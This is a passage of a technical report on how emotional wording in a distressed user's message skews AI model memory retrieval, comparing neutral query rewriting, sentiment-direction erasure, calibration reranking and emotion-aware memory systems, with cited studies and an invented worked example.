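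The researchers did not test emotional wording. Politeness is perhaps the closest style they tested, since it changes a question's social tone more than its content, and it had the least effect. They also tried HyDE, which has a language model write a hypothetical answer and then searches with that answer. HyDE and reranking tended to improve results overall, but retrieval remained about as sensitive to wording with either method. So putting a language model between the user and the search does not by itself make the search insensitive to style.

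*How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that decide for themselves whether to search. Twelve people reworded 600 factual questions without changing their meaning. The rewording reversed a model's decision to search in up to 55% of cases. When the model QwQ-32B planned its own searches, with Contriever as the retriever, its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 43.4% on reworded questions that needed several facts.

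ChatGPT decides when to look for past context, so a neutral restatement could affect whether it searches. A designer can limit this by having the assistant make that decision from the original message and use the restatement only as the search text. The human-written versions were also much shorter than the model-written ones, and shorter versions tended to lead later searches off topic. A rewrite that removes padding therefore needs to keep the details that help the search.

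### When rewriting makes the search worse

Many deployed systems already rewrite queries to improve them. *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (Kotte, 2026) examines when this backfires. Kotte had a small language model clarify each query and add relevant context, then searched with two embedding models, each in its standard form and after extra training. Rewriting lowered nDCG@10 by 9.0% on average on FiQA, a collection of 648 questions about personal finance. It had no effect when the queries were scientific claims. On 50 questions about COVID-19 it raised nDCG@10 by 5.1%, but the gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

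Kotte inspected the 20 FiQA queries whose results worsened most and found four kinds of damage. In each example below, the relevant document fell out of the top ten.

| What went wrong | Original wording | Rewritten wording | nDCG@10 before |
|---|---|---|---|
| A near-synonym replaced the right term | "transfer" stock into a retirement account | "rollover" | 1.00 |
| The model invented a context | "taking over payments" | the same phrase, on e-commerce platforms | 0.83 |
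| The model narrowed the request | paper form 1099 | form 1099-NEC | 0.63 |
| Formal words replaced everyday ones | doing your "homework" on stocks | conducting independent research | 1.00 |

The last kind is the most worrying for assistant memory. A user's messages and stored memories come from the same writer, so they probably share pet names, office slang and favourite phrases. If someone always calls the weekly review "the grilling", a rewriting model could easily treat that as emotional language and replace it with "performance meeting". The search may then miss every entry about the review.

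The prompt given to the rewriting model strongly affected how often rewriting hurt retrieval. Kotte measured a harm rate, the percentage of queries whose nDCG@10 fell after rewriting. On FiQA it was 23.6% for a minimal prompt, which told the model to keep technical terms, names and numbers and to add no new constraints. It was 35.3% for the standard prompt and 42.4% for an aggressive one that invited the model to expand and explain. The harm rate includes queries whose scores fell only slightly and leaves out gains on other queries, so it doesn't measure how many searches failed. The differences between prompts still support changing only words of feeling and judgement in a neutral rewrite.

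Kotte argues that a rewrite hurts retrieval when it moves the query away from the words used in the relevant documents, and helps when it moves the query toward them. Nearly all rewrites replaced some words, whether or not the results improved, so the direction of the changes mattered more than their number. *CORA* (2026), a study of searching for sounds with text descriptions, similarly found that a large change in the query embedding can do less damage than a small one in the wrong direction. But one result fits Kotte's explanation poorly. The minimal prompt reduced word overlap with the relevant documents more than the standard prompt did (2.5 points versus 1.4), yet it harmed fewer queries.

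It is unclear which of these collections a distressed message resembles. The FiQA questions were already clear and well matched to their documents, so rewriting had little to improve. Kotte expects rewriting to help more with messy conversational queries but did not test them. The aim also differs in a memory search, where the designer wants to stop "useless" in the message from matching "useless" in old complaints but keep the match on "presentation". A harm rate based only on relevance would count some of that intended change as damage.

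### When the user is searching for a feeling

Some messages should keep their emotional wording because the feeling is what the user wants to find. Restating "When did I last feel like this?" neutrally, as "the last time the user had this experience", leaves almost nothing to search for. If "anxious" is removed from "What helped last time I was this anxious?", the search might return advice about any problem.

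A router, either a small classifier or an extra line in the rewriting prompt, can send such messages to the search unchanged. It should also leave plain factual questions alone, since rewriting them adds risk without benefit. The system then rewrites only upset messages about an event or subject.

The router has to recognise what the user is asking for, which is harder than detecting emotion. Someone who writes "I'm falling apart, what's my sister's new address?" is upset but wants a fact, while someone who calmly writes "List the weeks this year when my mood was low" wants information about their feelings. In *TEMPER*, a simple classifier identified emotional versions almost perfectly from a language model's internal representations, but it would misroute both of these messages.

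*CG-Probes* (2026) suggests an easier way to build such a classifier. The researchers paired patients' questions on the same topic that differed in the degree of one property. They averaged the differences between the paired embeddings, which largely cancels the topic and leaves a direction for the property. For memory, each pair could be a message that seeks a feeling and one on the same subject that seeks a fact. The system already embeds the original message to search with it unchanged, so scoring that embedding along this direction would take almost no extra time. Nobody has yet tested the idea as a router for memory searches.

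Kotte had limited success routing queries with a classifier that predicted which rewrites would do harm. Even with information from the relevance labels, the classifier scored 0.593, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On FiQA, using it to decide when to rewrite gave an nDCG@10 of 0.499, compared with 0.500 for never rewriting and 0.448 for always rewriting. A perfect choice for every query would have reached only 0.530. Recognising a request for a feeling is probably easier than predicting a change in ranking, but these results are a reason to leave a message unchanged when the router is unsure.

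Another option is to search with both versions and take entries from the two lists in turn, skipping repeats. In the invented example, the original returns A, B and D and the restatement returns A, C and B, so the combined results are A, B and C whichever list goes first. This keeps the first results of the original search in case the user was asking about a feeling.

### Removing the sentiment direction from the embedding

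Instead of rewriting the words, a designer can remove tone from the numbers. The system first needs the sentiment direction, which runs from the average negative embedding to the average positive one, as in *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* (2025). If *w* is this direction scaled to length 1, the system removes it from the message's embedding *q* with

*q*′ = *q* − (*q* · *w*) *w*

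The similarity of the message to a memory *m* then becomes

*q*′ · *m* = *q* · *m* − (*q* · *w*)(*m* · *w*)

The last term is the part of the similarity due to shared tone. It is positive when the message and the memory are both negative, so it raises the similarity between a gloomy message and gloomy memories. Suppose neutral texts score 0 along *w*, the invented message scores −0.20, D scores −0.15 and C scores +0.15. Tone then adds 0.03 to D's similarity and subtracts 0.03 from C's. Without it, D falls to 0.73 and C rises to 0.75. If A and B lose about as much as D, the list becomes A, B and C, the same three entries that neutral rewriting returned.

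The formula changes only the message's embedding. Removing the direction from the memories too would give the same dot product, so the system can leave its stored embeddings as they are. It can also skip the subtraction when the router finds that the user is looking for a feeling.

More refined versions are called concept erasure. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that provably prevents any linear classifier from detecting a chosen property while changing the embeddings as little as possible. It finds the matrix *P* that minimises the average of ‖*PX* − *X*‖², where *X* is an embedding, while keeping the covariance between *PX* and the property's label at zero. With two labels, this condition makes the average positive and average negative embeddings identical. The tone gap that Naser Moghadasi measured would then be zero on the labelled examples, at least before the embeddings are rescaled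 to length 1.

*The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to text search, but erased the language or source of a text rather than its sentiment. In one test, the system had to find the document that described the same event in another language. Erasing language raised the share of searches that ranked the right document first from 18% to 83%. The paper reported no loss on standard tests unrelated to the erased property.

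Erasing tone would almost certainly achieve less than erasing language. Language dominated some of those embeddings. For paired Swiss court summaries, the direction of greatest variation separated German from French almost exactly. Naser Moghadasi found that the sentiment direction holds only a few percent of the variation. Removing it should therefore change few rankings, mainly those where candidates score close together, as C and D do.

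Removing a sentiment direction from the embeddings may also reduce relevance only slightly. *SkillRep* (2026), a study of how AI agents search for stored instructions, removed two or four random directions from document embeddings. Mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct result, here multiplied by 100) fell by no more than 0.01 from 63.31. A sentiment direction carries more meaning than a random one, so removing it should reduce relevance more.

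Fan and colleagues identify a more serious risk, which is that erasing a property correlated with content also distorts the content. In the invented history where 80% of entries about work setbacks were negative, a sentiment direction learned from the user's own memories would point partly toward work setbacks, so removing it would make the search worse at finding entries about them. Learning the direction from pairs of texts on the same subject, as in *CG-Probes*, should reduce the problem.

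Unlike rewriting, erasure can't swap "transfer" for "rollover" or invent an e-commerce platform. But only rewriting can shorten a rambling message or work out what the user needs to know, and it may get either wrong. A designer could compare the two on the same histories, with top-k retrieval as the baseline, and record each method's skew and the labelled memories it loses.

### The cost of the extra model call

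Each rewrite adds a language model call that the user must wait for before the search can start. The studies above give no measured delay or price for a neutral rewrite, though Jang and colleagues count calls. The model can be small, since the rewriting models in Kotte's main tests and in *TEMPER* had about 8 billion parameters. An intent check like the one Chen and colleagues used would add a second call. Erasure needs only a few thousand multiplications for a typical embedding and no model call.

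Rewriting a query can also change how much computation it takes to answer. When QwQ-32B planned its own searches on multi-step questions, making the question less formal changed the number of model calls by an average of 108%, counting increases and decreases alike. A memory system that runs only one search per message would avoid this.

Some assistants could avoid the separate call. Claude already writes its own search terms when it looks through past chats, so its developers could ask for neutral terms in that tool's instructions. But the model would choose those terms while reading the upset message, and the *TEMPER* result on instructions to ignore emotion is a reason to check whether it complies.

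## Reranking to match the user's history as a whole

A memory system can also search with the user's own words and then rerank the results. Film and song recommenders use a method called calibration, which reorders the candidates so that the mix of genres in the list resembles the mix in the user's history. A memory system could do the same with tones. Calibration weighs better balance against lost relevance instead of reserving places as a quota does. The designer sets how much each counts.

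In the invented example, calibration removes most of the emotional skew. But a user whose history is mostly negative would still get a mostly negative list, so the result depends heavily on which history the system matches. Researchers have measured the downsides of calibration for films, books and groceries, but apparently not for assistant memory.

### How calibration works

*Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) gives the example of a user who has watched 70 romance films and 30 action films. A system that knows nothing else is right 70% of the time if it predicts only romance, but 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 30% = 58% of the time if it predicts the two genres in a 70/30 mix. A system trained for accuracy therefore tends to drop the smaller interest. Steck proposed that the list should contain about 70% romance and 30% action.

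A recommender has no query, so the user's main interest fills the list. A memory search selects entries that match the message, so entries in a tone that makes up only a fifth of the history can fill the whole list. Calibration can correct both problems because it only compares the list with a target.

For each tone *t*, let *p*(*t*) be its share of the target, such as the user's whole history, and *q*(*t*) its share of the list. (Here *q* no longer stands for the query.) Steck first mixes 1% of the target into the list's shares:

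*q̃*(*t*) = 0.99 × *q*(*t*) + 0.01 × *p*(*t*)

He then measures the mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(*p* ‖ *q̃*) = Σ *p*(*t*) × ln(*p*(*t*) / *q̃*(*t*))

The divergence is 0 when the list matches the target and grows as the two differ. Without the 1% smoothing, it would be infinite whenever the list lacked a tone that the target contains. With the smoothing, a missing tone adds *p*(*t*) × ln 100, or about 4.6 times its share of the target. The same gap also counts more when the target share is small, so showing a genre 1% of the time when the target is 2% is a larger error than showing it 49% of the time when the target is 50%.

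The system looks for the list of k entries with the highest value of

(1 − *w*) × (summed relevance of the entries) − *w* × KL(*p* ‖ *q̃*)

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1. With *w* = 0, this is top-k retrieval.

Steck builds the list greedily, as MMR does, which reaches at least 63% of the best possible value for an equivalent form of the objective. *Ordered Submodularity and its Applications to Diversifying Recommendations* (Kleinberg, Ryu and Tardos, 2022) shows that this guarantee fails when higher places in the list count for more, but that greedy selection still reaches at least half the best value for a class of such objectives. An assistant with a short list hardly needs either guarantee, because there are only 1,140 ways to choose three entries from a pool of 20, and a program can check them all.

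### Two users with the same candidates

The table shows scores for four lists from the invented pool for two users, with *w* = 0.5 and similarity to the message as relevance. The first user has the history used so far, which is 20% negative, 50% neutral and 30% positive. The second has the same six candidates but a history that is 80% negative, 15% neutral and 5% positive.

| List | Summed similarity | Divergence, 20/50/30 history | Score | Divergence, 80/15/5 history | Score |
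|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D (three negative) | 2.42 | 3.36 | −0.47 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| A, B, C (two negative, one positive) | 2.38 | 2.03 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| A, B, E (two negative, one neutral) | 2.36 | 1.34 | 0.51 | 0.26 | **1.05** |
| A, C, E (one of each) | 2.26 | 0.07 | **1.10** | 0.48 | 0.89 |

The first user gets A, E and C, the same three entries that the tone quota returned. The second user gets A, B and E, with no positive memory. Equal quotas would have given both users the praised presentation, but under calibration a mostly negative list is correct for the second user, whose skew is −0.13.

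That list also contains the March failure and its retelling. Calibration counts tones but can't detect repeats, so it would need a separate repetition penalty.

In this pool, a weight of 0.5 favours balance much more than similarity. For the first user, any weight above about 0.07 gives the same list, because the candidates' similarities differ by only a few hundredths, while leaving out positive memories adds 0.3 × 4.6 ≈ 1.4 to the divergence. A designer who wants finer control would have to rescale either the similarity or the divergence.

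### What calibration costs in recommendation

Steck tested the method on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. He treated a rating of four stars or more as a play, which left about 10 million plays by 140,000 users. He then hid 1% of the plays and measured how often the recommendations included the hidden films.

| Weight *w* | Recall@10 | Divergence, 10 films | Recall@50 | Divergence, 50 films |
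|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.677 | 0.464 | 0.185 |
| 0.2 | 0.209 | 0.465 | 0.464 | 0.171 |
| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.274 | 0.464 | 0.141 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.128 | 0.463 | 0.092 |
| 0.95 | 0.121 | 0.065 | 0.453 | 0.037 |
| 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.417 | 0.009 |

With lists of ten films, a weight of 0.5 reduced the divergence by 60% and recall by one percentage point. At higher weights recall fell quickly, and at 0.99 it was less than half its original value. With lists of 50 films, calibration barely reduced recall up to a weight of 0.8. Short lists lose more recall because each change replaces a larger part of the list, and an assistant's three to six memories make a shorter list than any Steck tested.

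Later findings on accuracy conflict. Corrêa da Silva, Boaventura and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Distribution Structure on Calibrated Recommendation Systems*, describe an earlier study in which calibration raised precision. That study used people's original ratings, whereas Steck had reduced each rating to a yes or no.

How much accuracy a balanced list loses also depends on how accuracy is measured. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) uses Steck's example but assumes that the person watches only one film from the list. The most useful list then contains the genres in proportion. Once the list has several good romances, another adds little, while an action film covers the chance that the person wants action tonight. A reply to a distressed user may likewise draw on only one or two memories. If the system can't tell whether the user wants to understand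 a failure or remember a success, a list with both is safer, even though its summed similarity is lower.

*Calibrated Recommendations* (Corrêa da Silva and Jannach, 2025) surveys 53 papers. Of the studies, 88% relied only on stored data, and most concerned films or music. Only one paper reported a test in a live service. The test calibrated how popular the recommended items were, and users clicked on the recommendations as often as before. These findings don't show how much calibration would worsen the results of a memory search. Most of the studies count a recommendation as correct if the person later chose that item, but a message about feeling useless isn't followed by a comparable choice.

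### Putting relevance first

Steck took his results to suggest that the weight should start small and grow as the list fills, so that the top places keep the most relevant items. *Calibration-Disentangled Learning and Relevance-Prioritized Reranking for Calibrated Sequential Recommendation* (Jeon, Yoon and McAuley, 2024) uses a weight of *w*^(1/*i*) for place *i*. With *w* = 0.3, the weight is 0.30 for the first place, 0.55 for the second and 0.89 for the tenth.

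On data about films, books, groceries and video games, Jeon and colleagues' system balanced accuracy and calibration better than earlier methods. On the book data, accuracy even rose as *w* increased to 0.7. Part of the gain came from a new way of training the recommender, but the ordering also mattered. When they reversed it and calibrated the top places first, results were worse in most cases. Reranking was fast, taking 24 seconds for all 6,038 users in the film data.

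The invented example shows why the order could matter for memory. With a constant weight of 0.5, greedy selection takes E first, because half the first user's history is neutral. If a later step trimmed the list to one entry, the model would receive only the user's past request for a slide template. A constant weight of 0.05 puts A first but then adds B and E, which leaves out the praised presentation. The rising weight, starting from the same 0.05, selects A, E and C in that order.

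### All entries or only those on the subject

E gets a place because the user's whole history includes neutral entries such as recipes and train times. The target could instead be based only on entries about the subject of the message. If 60% of the first user's entries about performance at work are negative, 40% are positive and none are neutral, calibration with *w* = 0.5 returns A, B and C. This removes the slide template and keeps the praised presentation, but it also keeps the retold failure.

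The better target probably depends on how much the user's statement covers. Entries about the job are the evidence for and against "I'm useless at this job", but "Nothing ever goes right for me" is about the user's whole life, so pleasant entries about holidays and friends are relevant too.

How the system defines the subject also matters. If it files the message under "setbacks at work", nearly every entry in that group will be negative, and calibration will preserve the skew. A neutral subject such as "work" or "presentations" can include successes too. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach mention a study that avoided fixed categories by calibrating to clusters of items that each reflect one of the user's interests. In a memory store, a designer would have to check that such clusters had formed around subjects rather than moods.

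Even if the subject is well defined, a target based on it can be mostly negative, as it would be for the user who wrote about a brother mostly after a quarrel. That target may accurately reflect a difficult relationship, or only a few bad weeks.

### All years or recent months

Recommender systems often give recent choices more weight because tastes change. In Jeon and colleagues' target, each step back in time multiplies an item's weight by 0.9. The ten most recent items then hold 65% of the weight in a long history.

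In assistant memory, weighting recent entries more heavily could let the user's current mood influence retrieval again, through the target. Suppose the last ten entries are all negative after a bad week and carry 65% of the weight, while 20% of the earlier entries are negative. The target becomes 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.20 = 0.72, or 72% negative, so calibration would favour negative memories just when the user is low. If all entries in a history of 500 counted equally, the same ten would raise the negative share only from 20% to just under 22%.

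Counting every entry equally has the opposite fault. Someone whose partner died last month would get a target dominated by ordinary days, and someone who has recovered from a terrible year would keep getting that year's share of bad memories. Corrêa da Silva and colleagues describe research on finding the stretch of history that best represents a person's current interests, judged by accuracy and calibration together. Film data allows this test because it includes what the person chose next. Nobody has settled what the right stretch should predict for a distressed user, so a cautious starting point seems to be a fixed window of perhaps a year, with no extra weight for recent entries.

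### The life as lived and the life on record

Any target taken from the store describes what the system recorded. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how such a record forms. Eighty ChatGPT users in the United States and Europe requested their data under European privacy law and donated it. The data contained 2,050 saved memories from 65 of the 80 users.

The researchers searched the messages behind these memories for words such as "remember" and "store". Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained such a request, so ChatGPT created 96% of the memories without being asked. In the conversations that produced memories, it saved something from about 9% of the user's messages.

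GPT-4o then sorted the memories by content. About half (52%) contained something psychological, such as a wish, a plan or a belief. Of these, 73% recorded desires and 14% recorded emotions, so emotions appeared in roughly 7% of all memories. Dash and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT favours lasting information over passing states, in line with OpenAI's stated policy. They did not label memories as pleasant or unpleasant, so the study doesn't show which kind is more common. But if most entries record wishes and facts, a calibration system would classify many of them as neutral, and the target would contain little information about how the person has felt.

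The policy against saving sensitive details did not keep out all painful material. About 4% of the memories contained health information, and 35% of participants had at least one such memory. GPT-4o judged that 77% of the memories stated or paraphrased what the user had written and that 9% had weak support or none. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana, and the assistant saved a memory that the user likes Nirvana.

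This sample is small, and it covers the saved list, which ChatGPT's redesigned memory of June 2026 no longer relies on. A search over full past chats would draw on a record closer to everything the user typed, though that record would still leave out the days when the user had no reason to write.

If a designer doubts that the store is a fair record, Steck's method allows a correction. It mixes the user's own shares with a second distribution *p*₀:

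*p̄*(*t*) = β × *p*₀(*t*) + (1 − β) × *p*(*t*)

Steck suggests setting *p*₀ to either an equal share for every category or the average over all users. For the user with the 80/15/5 history, equal shares with β = 0.2 change the target to about 71/19/11. Calibration with *w* = 0.5 then returns A, C and E instead of A, B and E. With β = 1, the target is the same for everyone, as it is with equal quotas.

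### Whether balancing is itself an influence

Suppose a user learns that her assistant looks for a memory of a success whenever she writes about a failure. She might object that nobody asked how much encouragement she wanted, and that a company has decided how she should see herself. The objection applies to any target mix of memories, even one that matches her history exactly, because the memories shape the reply and the reply may shape how she sees her life.

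Studies of recommendation give the worry some support, although choosing a film or a song is very different from forming an opinion of oneself. Corrêa da Silva and Jannach describe an online experiment with 500 people in which calibration steered choices toward less popular and low-budget films. Participants did not think less of the recommendations, and they noticed the change only when the system explained it. In a music study with 40 people, the popularity of the recommended songs affected what participants chose but had no significant effect on their satisfaction.

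Keeping the usual baseline, top-k retrieval, is also a choice. For the invented message, it returns three setbacks from a history that is 20% negative. A designer may not have intended that result, but one who knows about it and leaves it in place has accepted it. Checking memories one at a time, as Dash and colleagues did for faithfulness, could miss the problem, because A, B and D could all pass and together still give a false picture of how the user is doing at work.

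This reply shows that top-k retrieval isn't neutral, but it doesn't show that any particular balance is right. Top-k retrieval follows the user's words, while calibration partly overrides them with a target the designer chose. A user who wants to talk through her failures has good reason to prefer top-k retrieval. Designers can reduce this difference by showing which memories a response used, as ChatGPT does with past chats, and by letting users change the weight or turn calibration off. People in the film experiment noticed calibration only when the system told them about it, so an unexplained setting would probably do little.

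The user with the 80/15/5 history is the hardest case. Matching that history may confirm a bleak view that partly reflects when she chose to write, but moving the target toward equal shares overrides the only record the system has of her. β sets the balance between these two options, and its value can't be derived mathematically.

### Choosing memories by how much they help

A designer could try to avoid choosing a balance by selecting memories for how much they improve the reply. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents ENOUGH, a system built on this principle. A small trained model takes the request, the records already chosen and the remaining candidates as input, then either adds one more record or stops. It may stop before adding any.

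During training, the value of a set of records has three parts:

value = gain + β × specificity − λ × cost

The gain is how much the records raise the probability of the correct answer compared with using no records. Specificity is how much more the user's own record helps than a similar record from someone else, which separates personal information from examples that would help with anyone's request. The cost term is the length the records add to the prompt, and the designer sets the weights β and λ. A record's value depends on which records have already been chosen, so a second copy of the same information adds little.

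Liu and colleagues tested ENOUGH on six personalised tasks, ranging from classification to writing short texts. On the two classification tasks, it was 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points more accurate than the best competing method with each of two language models. The gains are modest, and none of the tasks involved a chat assistant's memories or emotional messages.

In the invented example, such a system would probably reject B once it had A, and reject E whatever it had already chosen. Whether it chose C would depend on the replies used in training. Replies that mostly sympathised with the setback would train it to fetch setbacks, and replies that pointed to contrary evidence would train it to fetch successes. The six tasks came with correct answers in the form of labels, scores or texts. For "I'm useless at this job", someone would have to write or approve the replies used as correct answers,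 and that person's view of what helps would replace the target distribution.

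## Systems that choose memories for their emotional content

Some memory systems deliberately favour emotional memories. They pick memories that match the mood of the message, give extra weight to bad experiences, or look for the most intense memories. Their designers mostly wanted to make fictional characters or simulated people believable and tested for that, so good results don't show that a distressed user would benefit.

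*ENPMR-Bench* focuses instead on finding the memory that would best support someone who is upset. Its results suggest that this memory is often not the most similar one, and a balanced selection may miss it too. An assistant that balances a user's memories might also overlook danger signals and fail to notice that the user is getting worse.

### Matching the emotion of the message

*Emotional RAG* (Huang, Lan and colleagues, 2024) presents a memory search for role-playing agents, language models that imitate characters such as Beethoven or Hermione. Each character's memory holds its past dialogue. The search draws on the psychologist Gordon Bower's 1981 theory that people recall an event better when they are in the same mood as when they experienced it.

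In their system, GPT-3.5 rates every message and every memory from 1 to 10 on eight emotions: joy, acceptance, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation. If *e*_q and *e*_m are the lists of ratings for the message and the memory, the emotional distance between them is

emotional distance = 1 − cos(*e*_q, *e*_m)

The system adds or multiplies the distance in emotion and the distance in meaning, or it searches by one and reorders the results by the other. It then puts the ten closest memories into the prompt.

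The table shows the additive version applied to the invented example. The user's message is assumed to score 9 for sadness and 1 for everything else, and the distance in meaning is 1 minus cosine similarity.

| Entry | Assumed ratings (all others 1) | Distance in meaning | Emotional distance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (March presentation went badly) | sadness 5 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| B (the same failure, retold) | sadness 5 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
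| D (criticism of a budget sheet) | sadness 5 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| E (request for a slide template) | none | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| C (April presentation praised) | joy 9 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 1.01 |
| F (course completed) | joy 9 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 1.11 |

The top three are the same as with top-k retrieval, but the praised presentation now scores 0.75 below D instead of 0.04. Rewriting the query neutrally would no longer bring it into the top three if the system still rated the original message for emotion. Cosine similarity also depends very little on how strong a feeling is, so mildly sad memories match a very sad message almost perfectly.

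Huang and colleagues tested the system by giving the characters personality questionnaires. GPT-3.5 inferred a personality type from each character's answers, and the researchers compared it with the type that visitors to a website had voted for. The table converts their published proportions into the number of characters whose full four-letter Myers-Briggs type matched the vote, with ordinary retrieval and with emotional retrieval.

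| Model | InCharacter (32 characters) | CharacterEval (31) | Character-LLM (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | 7 → 9 | 1 → 2 | 1 → 3 |
| Qwen-72B | 11 → 15 | 3 → 4 | 1 → 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 → 14 | 2 → 4 | 2 → 3 |

Across all nine comparisons, the total rose from 44 to 55 out of 216. Most of the changes were only one or two characters, and GPT-3.5 did worse on the largest set. On the Big Five, another personality test, Qwen-72B improved from 3 fully correct characters to 8, while ChatGLM-6B fell from 4 to 3 and GPT-3.5 stayed at 6.

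Huang and colleagues also present the gains as support for Bower's theory, but a language model's score on a personality test is weak evidence about how people remember. A melancholy character probably should recall melancholy scenes, but an assistant would be matching memories to the user's mood, which may not help the user.

### Later systems that record emotion

Later work treats this kind of search as a weighted sum, λ × (similarity in meaning) + (1 − λ) × (emotional match). Xie, Lang and colleagues (2026) argue in *VoiceMem* that such a search does little to connect feelings with one another or to build a picture of them over time. Their memory for voice assistants keeps facts in one store and feelings in another. The second store separates lasting traits from feelings about a particular person or event, so a user who is angry with her brother isn't recorded as an angry person. When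 she mentions him, the system retrieves her feelings about him along with the facts.

VoiceMem beat the next-best system by 1.89 points on a combined score from three benchmarks of how well a system captures the user's personality. Its search took 134 milliseconds. These figures don't measure whether conversations with the system helped users.

*ETAMem* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a sentiment classifier to label each memory negative, neutral or positive. It puts neutral memories in a tree of events and negative and positive ones in a tree of feelings, while a third tree arranges all memories by date. For each question, the system takes more results from the trees in which a few branches clearly match best, and at least one from every tree. Its accuracy was higher than that of the best earlier systems by a relative 12.46% on LoCoMo and 7.96% on a version of LongMemEval.

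This is close to the tone quota described earlier, since the tree of feelings always gets a place among the retrieved memories. But the tree mixes pleasant and unpleasant memories, so a distressed user could still receive only unhappy ones. Splitting it into a pleasant tree and an unpleasant tree would create a real tone quota, with the same risk of labelling errors.

A system can learn how much weight to give emotion. *Learn to Memorize* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses several scores, including emotional relevance, and trains a small network to set the weight of each score for every pair of situation and memory. The network learns from past interactions that succeeded, for example by producing a correct answer. Such a system would learn to match moods only if doing so led to what its designers counted as success.

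### Giving bad memories extra weight

A simpler approach is to favour bad memories whatever the current mood. It builds on *Generative Agents* (2023), a simulation of people in a small town, each controlled by a language model. A simulated person retrieves memories by the score

score = recency + importance + relevance

with each part scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Relevance is similarity to the current situation, and importance is the language model's rating, from 1 to 10, of how poignant the event is. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most memory systems based on retrieval still use this scheme. Poignancy measures intensity, so a wedding and a funeral can get the same rating.

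van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, describe a variant that adds a fourth part for valence. This is the strength of the feeling on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by 1.5 if the feeling is negative. Praise with a strength of 0.8 adds 0.8 to a memory's score, and an insult of the same strength adds 1.2. A very bad memory can gain up to 1.5, more than recency, importance or relevance can contribute. Unlike Emotional RAG, this rule would also bring complaints to mind when someone is cheerful.

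The variant appears in a student exercise set in a café. Two simulated baristas, Dolores and Maeve, have the same personality and the same moody manager, Bernard, but only Dolores's memory has the negative bias. The bias is meant to be realistic, since psychological research finds that people remember insults longer than compliments. The textbook describes the effects as measurable but gives no figures.

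The comparison also changes two things at once. Dolores's memory favours emotional events over neutral ones and bad events over good ones, while Maeve's has no valence term. A third barista with the valence term but no multiplier for bad events would separate the two effects. Dwelling on an insult makes a barista believable as a character, but an assistant with the same memory would keep returning to its user's failures.

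### Choosing the most intense memories

*PsychoAgent* is meant to model how people with mixed feelings behave in a conflict. It takes 30 similar memories and keeps the 10 with the highest salience, a number between 0 and 1 for how much the event matters emotionally.

In one test, a simulated mother called Sara finds a late electricity notice, and her partner says the missed payment is no big deal. One of her memories is of a childhood winter when the power was cut off while adults argued about money. That memory explains why the notice upsets her, but a search by similarity alone could easily rank it below routine entries about bills. Cases like this are the strongest argument for a search that takes emotion into account.

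The researchers wrote three scenarios, on family finances, criticism at work and a friend's betrayal. Each had 36 emotional memories, and the researchers marked 10 of them in advance as critical to the conflict. The table compares the full system with two simpler ones. Each system retrieved 20 memories, including factual ones.

| System | Critical memories found | Mean similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity, then salience | 93.3% | 0.718 |
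| Similarity only, separate factual and emotional stores | 50.0% | 0.729 |
| Similarity only, one store | 66.7% | 0.734 |

Most of the gain of 43 percentage points, which came with a loss of only 0.011 in similarity, seems to follow from how the researchers built the test. In the family scenario, the ten critical memories are the ten to which they assigned the highest salience. A search that ranks by salience will find them as long as they survive the first step, which removes only 6 of the 36 memories. The result confirms that the ranking works as intended, but it doesn't show that salience picks out the memories that matter. In an assistant, a model would have to rate the salience, and in the MemEmo tests, systems often rated emotional intensity badly.

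Selecting by salience also favoured unhappy memories in the family scenario. Eight of the ten critical memories are negative (80%), compared with 23 of all 36 (64%), so retrieving all ten would produce an emotional skew of +0.16 relative to the emotional store.

Five people rated 27 replies without knowing which system had produced them. The full system averaged 4.76 out of 5 and the other two averaged 4.62 and 4.60, but the differences were not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for how each person used the scale. The raters judged qualities such as naturalness and consistency with the character, and none of them was seeking comfort. To avoid repetition that resembles rumination, the researchers advise designers to limit how often the same memory returns and to let its salience fade when nothing new supports it.

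### Finding the memory that meets a need

*ENPMR-Bench* matches four needs from Maslow's hierarchy, a theory of human motivation, to types of memory, using a mapping developed with human experts.

| Unmet need | How it shows | Type of memory to recall |
|---|---|---|
| Physiological | Tiredness, hunger or discomfort | Preference |
| Love and belonging | Loneliness or rejection | Relationship |
| Esteem | Low confidence, sensitivity to others' opinions | Highlight or relationship |
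| Self-actualisation | Lack of purpose, doubts about one's own worth | Goal, power or highlight |

A highlight is an achievement or a moment of recognition, and a power is something the person is good or bad at. "I'm useless at this job" suggests a need for esteem, so the mapping selects a highlight such as the praised April presentation. Top-k retrieval leaves it out, and a balanced list would add a failure and a request for a slide template, which the mapping gives no reason to mention. If the user were lonely, the best memory might be of an old friend who is unconnected to work and not among the candidates. Similarity and balance are based on how memories relate to the message or to the user's history, not on what the person needs.

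The benchmark contains 1,872 short dialogues in Chinese with invented users. For each dialogue, the researchers chose a memory of the type the need called for, and GPT-4o wrote the dialogue around it while avoiding two or three similar memories. Only the chosen memory counts as correct.

Embedding search performed poorly. The best of four models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, ranked the intended memory first in 9.46% of cases and in the top ten in 46.42%. The other three ranked it in the top ten in 41% to 45% of cases.

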